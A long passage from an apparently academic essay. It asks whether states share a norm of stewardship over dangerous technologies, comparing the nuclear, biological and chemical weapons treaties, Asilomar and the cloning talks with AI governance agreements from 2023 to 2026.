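The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which grew out of a 1953 speech by President Eisenhower and began work in Vienna in 1957, was a much more modest body. It helps its members, now about 180, to use nuclear technology and checks that they don't divert material to weapons. It inspects facilities that belong to others rather than owning mines or running plants itself, which is roughly the approach Lilienthal's panel had thought would be inadequate.

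Ireland campaigned from 1958 for an agreement to stop nuclear weapons spreading, and the superpowers came to support the idea in the 1960s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises only the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. The other members accept IAEA inspections and promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995.

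Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues think the NPT became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep more countries from getting the bomb. This is an unusually clear example of great power management. The five recognized nuclear-weapon states have a privilege to match their special responsibility, because they may keep their weapons while they negotiate disarmament. Buzan and Falkner found no such matching privilege in climate politics.

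The Non-Proliferation Treaty has worked by its main measure, the number of countries with nuclear weapons. President Kennedy worried in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2026) counts nine, with a total of about 12,187 warheads, down from around 70,000 in the mid-1980s. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. South Africa dismantled its six bombs before it joined in 1991.

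States came closest to technology stewardship in the nuclear field after an accident at a civilian plant. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government told its neighbours nothing, and workers at a Swedish power station discovered the radiation two days later. By September governments had negotiated a convention that obliges members to warn others of such accidents. In 1994 they added a convention on the safety of civilian nuclear power plants. Each member is responsible for the plants in its jurisdiction and explains its record to the others at regular meetings. This arrangement closely resembles an environmental treaty and may owe something to the environmental norm, since fallout is pollution that crosses borders.

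### The nuclear bargain in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. Guterres (2026) pointed out in *Statement by the Secretary-General* that neither country's strategic arsenal was under any binding limit for the first time in more than half a century. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep respecting the treaty's main limits while the two sides worked out a replacement. They have not started negotiating one.

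That spring the NPT's members held their five-yearly review conference in New York and failed, for the third time in a row, to agree on a final document. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, went through four drafts but didn't put the last one forward for adoption. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what he cut or softened to win agreement, including calls for a successor to New START, a promise of no first use, and human control over nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, the United States insisted that the text criticise Iran, while Iran rejected this and wanted it to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. SIPRI notes that the first of those attacks, in June 2025, led to the end of the IAEA's continuous monitoring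 in Iran, although the attackers had said their aim was to prevent proliferation. Nuclear powers had also blocked agreement at the two previous conferences, the United States in 2015 and Russia in 2022.

The three largest nuclear powers still act as managers of the international system when it suits them. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). They set no timetable, and Putin said afterwards that nobody would have to comply with their declaration (Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). It also defended the immunity of state officials in international courts, which led Jonathan Eyal, a London security analyst, to conclude that "the big powers dictate, the small powers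 suffer".

Holsti excluded the great powers from his list of institutions because they neglect their responsibilities about as often as they fulfil them, and the nuclear record of 2026 supports his view. But the non-nuclear states have mostly kept their commitment not to acquire nuclear weapons. The NPT has 191 members by the UN's count, which still includes North Korea, and none of the others has left over the nuclear powers' broken promise to disarm. Some have tried to shame the nuclear powers instead. In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and more than seventy have joined it, none of them nuclear-armed.

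### A ban without inspectors

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile. His reasons were mainly practical. Germs were unreliable on the battlefield, the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter attacks, and a cheap weapon of mass destruction would mostly help America's weaker enemies. Britain had proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972, two months before the Stockholm conference. The convention took effect in 1975 and now has 190 members.

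The Biological Weapons Convention was the first treaty to ban an entire category of weapons. Members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. The ban depends on purpose because the same microbe can be used in a vaccine or a bomb. The negotiators didn't create an inspectorate. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the suspected member may have a veto.

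The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the official documents of the Biological Weapons Convention, and it broke the treaty almost immediately. In about 1973 its leaders set up Biopreparat, nominally a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, to help develop weapons from plague, anthrax and other diseases. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

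The secrecy is evidence that Soviet leaders knew what other states expected of them, but not that they accepted the norm. Under Floyd's method of looking for matching conduct, the Soviet case counts heavily against the norm. Environmental offenders can't hide so easily. Anyone with the right instruments can measure carbon dioxide in the air, but a weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine laboratory from outside.

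Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent the late 1990s writing a protocol on inspections. The United States rejected it in July 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and expose the secrets of honest companies and defence laboratories. Verification returned to the agenda only in 2022, when a review conference created a working group on strengthening the treaty. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that by August delegates had agreed or nearly agreed on 93.5 per cent of a draft report, but had only five working days left before their mandate ran out in December. Most of that text is about creating advisory bodies and discussing verification further, so even if delegates agreed on all of it, inspections would not begin soon. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that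 without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

### A ban with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the strictest of these treaties. It opened for signature in January 1993, took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. Egypt and North Korea are among the few countries outside it, and Israel has signed but not ratified. Members declare their stockpiles, destroy them under inspectors' supervision, and open parts of their chemical industry to routine visits. Any member can also demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another country at short notice, although none ever has. The treaty also restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay out, much as the Montreal Protocol does with ozone-depleting substances.

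Governments could agree on all this partly because the weapons were no longer worth much to the strongest of them. The United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their stocks. Chemical companies helped design the inspections to protect their trade and reputation. The treaty's enforcement body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), finished supervising the destruction of all declared stockpiles in 2023. No environmental treaty except perhaps the Montreal Protocol has done as well.

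States have still used chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a nerve gas attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and declared a stockpile for destruction. SIPRI reports that OPCW investigations later proved it had used chemical weapons several times from 2014. The members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, and the new Syrian government has promised to dismantle what remains. Russia denies developing the nerve agent that poisoned a former spy in England in 2018. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026) describes British sanctions on seven scientists and two laboratories over that attack and the death of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's governing council in November 2023. No government has faced even these mild penalties for missing a climate target.

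### Scientists as regulators

Weapons treaties concern technologies that states want to use, but in the early 1970s biologists faced a danger that might come from ordinary research. They had learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to another's, producing what they called recombinant DNA. Some wanted to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and colleagues asked what would happen if the altered bacteria escaped. In July 1974 eleven leading scientists, chaired by the biochemist Paul Berg, published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments.

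Researchers appear to have complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk, using sealed laboratories for the most dangerous work and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and to defer a few experiments. In 1976 the American government turned these principles into rules for the research it funded, and other countries adopted similar ones. Governments relaxed the rules over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

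Asilomar, often cited as proof that scientists can govern a dangerous technology themselves, worked quickly but under favourable conditions. A small community did nearly all the research, with public money that governments could withhold, and there was hardly any biotechnology industry yet. The organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended while their government was building a secret programme to apply the same techniques to weapons.

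For the English School, the more important limit is that the norm never became a norm between states. National agencies adopted it from scientists, but no government raised recombinant DNA at the General Assembly, as Sweden had raised the environment, and no state accepted a duty to other states for what its laboratories did. This may have been a sign of success, because foreign ministries had little reason to take up a problem that seemed under control.

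### The cloning vote

Governments tried to write a treaty on human cloning after Scottish researchers announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. That November the members of UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, declared that cloning people was contrary to human dignity. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a binding convention against it. The negotiation proved difficult, even though hardly any government defended the cloning of babies.

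The proposed treaty against human reproductive cloning failed because countries disagreed about cloning embryos for medical research. The United States, Costa Rica, the Vatican and others wanted to ban that too, but Britain, China and other countries that permitted it refused. Supporters of the wider ban would not accept a treaty limited to reproductive cloning because they thought it would imply approval of research cloning. In November 2003 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to postpone the matter. In March 2005 the Assembly voted 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions, to adopt a non-binding declaration against all human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity. Britain announced that it would continue its research.

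Dozens of countries have banned reproductive cloning in their own laws, and no one has credibly reported a cloned child. So states behave alike without a treaty. At Stockholm in 1972 they had been able to cover their disagreements with vague wording, but in the cloning negotiations each side regarded vague wording as a defeat.

### Are the prohibitions part of what a civilised state is?

Richard Price argues in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that the prohibition on poison gas goes deeper than treaties. He asks why gas is condemned more than shells and flamethrowers, which also kill horribly. Most explanations point to its cruelty or its limited military value, and he finds neither sufficient. In 1899, delegates at The Hague banned shells that spread poison gas, before armies had any worth using. Armies broke that ban on a huge scale in the First World War. In the Second, the main powers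 held large stocks of gas but did not use them against one another on European battlefields.

Price argues that abstaining from chemical weapons had become a mark of civilised states. It also excluded others, because states showed less restraint towards people they considered uncivilised. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used gas in China. A rule that helps define who belongs to international society, and what members may do to each other, is close to Buzan's idea of a primary institution.

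Nina Tannenwald makes a related case in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), which asks why no state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. Fear of retaliation cannot be the whole answer, because the United States had a monopoly or a huge advantage for several years, and it later fought non-nuclear opponents in Vietnam and Iraq. Tannenwald traces American decisions through the records of several wars. During the Korean War, some officials treated the stigma against nuclear weapons as an obstacle. In 1953 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told colleagues that the taboo would have to be destroyed so that the weapons could be used. His remark is good evidence for her argument, because he wanted to be rid of the taboo and had no reason to exaggerate it. By the Gulf War of 1991, Tannenwald finds, leaders hardly considered using nuclear weapons and saw non-use as part of what made the United States a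 civilised country.

There are serious objections to the idea of a nuclear taboo. T. V. Paul, another political scientist, instead describes a tradition of non-use, which leaders maintain partly to protect their reputation and could abandon in an emergency. In 2017 Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published a survey in which nearly 60 per cent of Americans approved of a hypothetical nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians if it spared 20,000 American soldiers. The taboo may therefore be stronger among officials than among voters. SIPRI also reports that several nuclear powers are giving the weapons a larger role in their strategies and lowering the threshold for using them.

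The chemical taboo does fairly well on the third test taken from Falkner and Buzan, which is whether a norm affects what states are and do. A government that gasses people now denies it, and other states treat it as something close to an outlaw. The nuclear taboo is harder to judge because it covers only use, and possession still brings prestige. Neither taboo covers a state's responsibility for a risky technology that it doesn't turn into a weapon.

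### Separate bans under great power management

A less generous interpretation is that the great powers gave up only the weapons they could do without. Nixon abandoned biological weapons because he had nuclear ones. The superpowers abandoned chemical weapons when the Cold War was ending and their stocks were an expensive nuisance. They restricted nuclear weapons mainly for other states. On this view, the treaties are products of an institution Bull had already listed in 1977, and no new one is needed to explain them.

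Great power management fits the dates well, but it doesn't explain why Price's chemical weapons taboo began in 1899 among states that were planning to fight one another, or why small states wrote the nuclear ban of 2017 against the wishes of every nuclear power. It also can't explain why Syria's government bothered to deny using chemical weapons.

In *A quantitative approach to studying hierarchies of primary institutions in international society*, Schouenborg and Taeuber (2021) tried to settle some of these questions by using software to count keywords in all 216 disarmament resolutions that the General Assembly adopted in its sessions from 1989 to 1998. They chose keywords for 14 institutions on Buzan's lists; for example, they used "treaty" for international law and "greenhouse" for environmental stewardship. The table gives each institution's share of all the references.

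| Institution | Share of references |
|---|---|
| Great power management | 35.12% |
| International law | 28.43% |
| Diplomacy | 21.47% |
| War | 4.37% |
| Environmental stewardship and eight others | between 0.21% and 4.37% each |
| Nationalism | 0.21% |

This supports the view that disarmament belongs to the great powers less strongly than it first appears to, because the keyword "nuclear" accounts for 99.33 per cent of the references to great power management. Schouenborg and Taeuber argue that the keyword is appropriate because Bull and later writers treated nuclear weapons as the main example of great powers managing order together, but they accept that other scholars may disagree. They also checked a tenth of the 3,704 uses of the word and found no errors, but this could confirm only that the resolutions were about nuclear matters. A resolution in which small states demand that the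 nuclear powers disarm is counted the same way as one that accepts those powers' privileges.

Great power management ranks first only because "nuclear" counts as a reference to it. Without that word, about 25 of its roughly 6,900 references would remain, and it would fall to somewhere near nationalism. The problem is milder for the other two at the top of the ranking. Any UN resolution on arms will mention treaties, and many of the 1,728 uses of "conference" must come from the name of the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's negotiating forum in Geneva.

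The low figure for environmental stewardship suggests that diplomats kept weapons and the environment separate in the decade when the environmental norm was most successful. It doesn't count against Falkner, because nobody would expect resolutions on missiles to discuss deforestation. The researchers could not have found technology stewardship by this method, since it was not on the list.

### Do the parts add up to one norm?

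The best candidate for a common rule is Security Council Resolution 1540. The Council passed it in April 2004, worried about terrorists and a Pakistani network that had sold nuclear technology. It requires every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of private groups, to pass laws for this purpose, and to control related materials on its territory. This is very close to a duty to prevent harm from the technology a state hosts, and it applies even to countries that never joined the treaties on these weapons. But the Council's fifteen members, including five permanent members with nuclear weapons, imposed it on all other states, and it covers only these weapons and their means of delivery.

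Before AI became a diplomatic subject, states had never jointly declared that they have a duty to the world to care for dangerous technology in general. Technology stewardship therefore fails the first test, the clear statement of a norm, which environmental stewardship passed in 1972. It does better on the second test, because the IAEA and the OPCW have inspection powers that UNEP lacks. On the third, the taboos have changed how states behave, but only towards particular weapons. On the fourth, inspections have limited sovereignty in specific places, such as uranium plants and chemical works, without changing what governments think sovereignty means for technology in general. In 2022, a state usually had far fewer obligations when it hosted a new and risky civilian technology than when it hosted a nuclear reactor.

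Whales, oil spills and migrating birds had separate treaties long before anyone spoke of a duty towards the environment as a whole. Dangerous technologies were in a similar position in 2022. Their institutions were stronger, but no mass movement saw them as one problem. They also differ from one another more than environmental problems do. Campaigners against pesticides and for whales could both say they were defending nature, but few people who worried about nerve gas in the 1990s thought they shared a movement with people who worried about cloned embryos.

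## What states and companies have agreed on AI, 2023 to 2026

Governments had discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014, but they first met about the dangers of advanced AI in general in November 2023, at a summit the British government hosted at Bletchley Park. ChatGPT had come out a year earlier, and in May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives had signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States, China and India, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the European Union. They warned that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

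The governments were less definite about who had to prevent it. In the Declaration they gave "actors developing frontier AI capabilities" a "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, which they could meet through testing, for example. In practice those actors were a few mostly American companies. The governments promised to cooperate and to meet again, but they did not accept responsibility to one another for what a company on their territory might build. States had accepted that kind of responsibility for pollution at Stockholm in 1972.

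### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Companies went further than governments at the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu, agreed to publish thresholds at which the risks from a model would be intolerable. They committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. But each company chooses its own thresholds and decides itself whether a model has crossed them, much as each government sets its own target under the Paris Agreement on climate.

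Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a separate statement in Seoul. They recognised their "role" in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models in their jurisdictions, and in promoting outside evaluations of those models. No other summit text comes as close to Principle 21 of the Stockholm Declaration, which makes a state responsible for private activities within its jurisdiction. But recognising a role is a weaker commitment than accepting responsibility, and the ministers didn't single out harm to other countries. China took part in the Seoul summit but didn't sign the statement.

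France called the third summit, in February 2025, an "Action" summit, and its organisers gave safety much less room. More than 60 signatories, including China, India and Brazil, endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI whose first priority was access to the technology. The United States and Britain refused to sign. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The British government's objection was nearly the opposite, that the text contained too little on national security and on how governance would work in practice. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) attributes both refusals to the words "inclusive and sustainable", which fits the American position but not the reason Britain gave.

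The United States and Britain signed again at the fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, where nearly 90 countries and international organisations endorsed a declaration about spreading the benefits of AI. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the same summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The United States could still sign because the declaration is voluntary and requires nothing specific of anyone.

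The New Delhi declaration had roughly three times as many signatories as the Bletchley one, but the subject had changed from catastrophic harm to shared benefits. The climate duty also became less specific as more states took it on between the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement, but the subject was still emissions.

### At the United Nations

In 2024, the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on civilian uses of AI without a vote. The United States wrote the first, adopted in March, on using "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. In it, members called on one another to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. China wrote the second, adopted in July, on helping developing countries build their own abilities in AI. Natorski found that most of the American text's first sponsors were developed countries, while most of the Chinese text's were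 developing countries. Each power then formed a "group of friends" around its resolution, with about 70 countries in the American group and 80 in the Chinese one. The Netherlands and South Korea launched a separate resolution on military uses of AI, which the Assembly adopted by a recorded vote in December.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two permanent bodies, an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity and may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Dialogue is a regular meeting that ends with a summary by its chairs. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. American diplomats called the panel an overreach.

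The UN's scientific panel on AI first met in New York on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, said that science could not rule out catastrophic harm from increasingly capable AI, whether the AI acted on its own or malicious users directed it. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel also said that governments need evidence to act well, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late.

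A few days later António Guterres opened the first session of the Dialogue in Geneva. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026), he named safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as four priorities. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the panel's scientists need freedom from political influence but must also stay in touch with political realities. He thinks the panel will depend on this fragile balance, and that such bodies wither when they lose it.

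### A treaty without ratifications

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has written the only general treaty on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. Countries that join must make sure that public authorities use AI consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also address the risks from private companies, but each country may choose to do this by applying the treaty's rules to companies or by taking other measures. The treaty does not cover national defence, and countries need not apply it to national security. They must consider whether some uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban.

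Non-members, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, helped to draft the convention. Natorski reports that the most sensitive talks took place behind closed doors because the Americans did not want to disclose states' positions. The United States signed the convention in 2024, under President Biden. By March 2026, 18 countries and the EU had signed it, but none had ratified it (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, 2026). It needs five ratifications to enter into force, so it was not yet binding.

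This is nevertheless the only text of the period in which states legally commit to dealing with harm from AI built by others under their jurisdiction. It mainly concerns harm to people's rights. If a company released a model that helped criminals abroad attack power stations, it would be hard to identify a rule that the company's country had broken.

### Beijing, Washington and a hotline

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. It will be based in Shanghai, and its stated aim is AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among the founders, but no Western country.

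The Chinese government set out its position in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, in a Global AI Governance Initiative. It asked countries that supply AI to respect the sovereignty and laws of those that receive it. Natorski notes that it treats states as the only participants in international cooperation. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), by a group of mostly Chinese experts led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, makes a similar case. It calls for a system centred on the UN and blames export controls and "technological blockades" for making countries less willing to cooperate on safety.

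The United States and China, which develop nearly all frontier AI, have also negotiated directly. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. On 20 September 2026, the Trump administration's Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that each government alert the other to serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks.

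Trump and Xi accepted the idea at their Washington summit the same week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical. In both, the two countries agree to set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House wrote "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese wrote "AI". Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, found no major breakthroughs in the summit as a whole, though some experts valued the working groups as a way to stop problems from escalating. Almost two months later, the public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

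Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He described the task as reconciling "the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership". But *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which carries his speech, reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

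Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told a television interviewer the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. If his account is right, this goes well beyond the 2024 understanding. How much the agreement requires depends largely on the meaning of "involved", which could be approving every strike or merely having switched the system on. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that the leaders agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety and, by Trump's account, discussed superintelligence with interest but without defining it specifically.

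### Limits that companies proposed

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. The Next Web described the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would move over time, and a company could pass each one only after showing it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

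Rivals can only keep to a limit that they measure in the same way. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads a passage and, before each word, assigns a probability to every word that might come next. If the N words that actually come next had the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, the model's perplexity is

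(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Better models have lower scores.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. Such training can make a model much better at breaking into computers, for example, without making it much better at predicting text, so a company could stay under the limit while its models became more dangerous.

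The two companies disagree on a technical question, but both seem willing to discuss limits, which is further than their governments have gone in public. They have not agreed on anything yet, and other developers would have to join. The exchange continues a pattern that began at Bletchley, in which the promises about dangerous models come from the companies that build them.

### Agencies that exist only on paper

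Researchers have designed much stronger arrangements than any government has accepted. Natorski cites a survey of 47 proposals for international AI institutions, and many designs borrow from the IPCC, the IAEA or the European physics laboratory CERN. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the treaty proposals published since 2023. Most would regulate a model by the amount of computation used to train it. Training computation is a rough guide to what a model can do, but inspectors could find and count the chips because they come from a concentrated supply chain.

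The proposed thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and several plans have more than one. Under a draft treaty by Tolga Bilge, developers would have to follow safety rules above 10²³ operations. Only a joint international laboratory could train the larger models, and nobody could use more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model. OpenAI probably used about that many for GPT-4, which it released in 2023, so the treaty would have prohibited most frontier models released since. The joint laboratory is based on an idea similar to the Acheson-Lilienthal plan of 1946, which proposed international control of dangerous nuclear plants.

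Designers of these treaties also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would make developers show that a model is safe before continuing. Another researcher, Righetti, assumes that officials will have to show that a model is dangerous. He wants tests that would persuade the public, such as a controlled trial of whether AI helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Governments faced a similar choice over CFCs in 1987 and put the burden on those who wanted delay.

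Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would audit models above a computation threshold and could pause their development. The American government, which rejects global governance of AI in principle, is unlikely to give foreign auditors that power over its companies.

### One duty or several wishes?

The first test requires joint public declarations and a clear duty that clearly falls on someone. Governments have made such declarations about AI. The table compares how clearly each text states a duty and who bears it.

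| Text | Main subject | Who is to prevent harm |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Safety | Mainly the developers |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | Safety | Each company, by its own thresholds |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | Developers, with a role for governments |
| UN resolutions on civilian AI, 2024 | Development and access | States and others, where human rights are at risk |
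| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Human rights | Its members, once it is in force |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Access and sustainability | Nobody in particular |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Access and development | Nobody in particular |
| US-China understanding, 2026 | Incidents and military use | Each government warns the other |

States have at least four competing aims for AI: to make it safe, to get access to it, to help poorer countries develop with it, and to keep control of it on their own territory. Only safety is a candidate for a norm of technology stewardship.

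Diplomats often pair preventing harm with sharing benefits, but the two place different demands on a state. A duty to prevent harm may require a country to hold back a technology it already has, and other countries can accuse it of a breach if it doesn't. A wish to share benefits would have the same country pass the technology on, but creates no obligation it could breach. The two aims can also conflict. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, helps a university in a poor country and a criminal gang equally, and cannot take the weights back. The Founex experts reconciled environmental care with development before the Stockholm conference, but nobody has yet found an equivalent for AI that most governments accept.

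Shared vocabulary hides some of the disagreement. Golpayegani and colleagues compared 13 documents on AI published between 2018 and 2025 by the EU, the OECD, the G20, UNESCO, the UN and the Council of Europe. They coded six by hand, and 18 of the 75 concepts they identified appeared in all six. But they concluded that terms such as "trustworthy" and "human-centric" often stand for different values in different bodies. Accountability, a core principle of the EU's early guidelines, was less common in its later documents, which focus more on compliance and enforcement. Eight of the 13 documents come from the EU, and none comes from a summit or from the US or Chinese government, so the real differences are probably wider than the ones they measured.

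Natorski argues that the agreed texts also assume AI is inevitable. Governments describe AI as the start of a new era, present its arrival as certain, and weigh its opportunities against its risks, so their only choice seems to be whether to manage it or suffer it. This would be a problem for any duty of stewardship, because a state can hardly be responsible for preventing something that nobody can prevent. But his evidence does not fully support his conclusion. Much of it consists of phrases such as AI "dramatically changing our world", and a diplomat can call a change dramatic without thinking it unavoidable. The companies at Seoul promised that in certain circumstances they would not develop a model at all, and Altman and Brockman have now said much the same about superintelligence.

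On the first test, AI is behind where the environment was in 1972. Governments have stated the danger of AI at least as strongly as they stated the danger to the environment at Stockholm, but they have not written that preventing it is the duty of all governments, as they did for protecting the human environment.

### Many bodies, few powers

States have quickly built institutions around AI, including the UN panel and Dialogue, the Shanghai organisation, the summits, the work of the OECD and a network of national AI safety institutes. By early 2025, according to Scholefield and colleagues, Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada all had an institute or something similar. None of these bodies can inspect a company against its government's wishes or stop a model. That alone doesn't disqualify them, since UNEP began with an underfunded office and had no enforcement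 powers either.

More seriously, the bodies rest on different norms. The safety institutes test models for dangers, while the UN Dialogue and the Shanghai organisation are at least as much about fair access. Some bodies have also moved away from safety. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and a few months later the Trump administration turned the American one into a Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Spandler criticises English School writers for treating organisations as mere expressions of a norm. That criticism is useful here, because we can learn very little from the large number of AI organisations in 2026 about what states believe they owe one another.

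### What have states given up?

If technology stewardship were affecting conduct, some state should have given up an advantage because of it, and the EU has the best claim to have done so. Under its AI Act, companies that offer models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations must assess and reduce the risks to society, and the law applies to foreign companies whose systems affect people in the EU. Because of these rules, Europeans probably got some new products later. But Europe has few frontier developers, so most of the burden falls on American firms. The European Commission also proposed in November 2025 to delay other parts of the law, after companies complained about the cost.

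American policy has mostly gone the other way. A Biden executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. His administration restricts AI mainly to keep it from China. According to BigGo Finance, it tightened controls on advanced chips again just before the Shenzhen meeting. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, counts chips and export controls among the big disputes the leaders left open. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new curbs would test the détente.

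China, which had long condemned AI export controls, drafted its own in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* describes a list of 23 AI technologies, including ones for models, agents and computing clusters. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. A state that took stewardship seriously might well control exports, as Security Council Resolution 1540 already requires for weapons materials.

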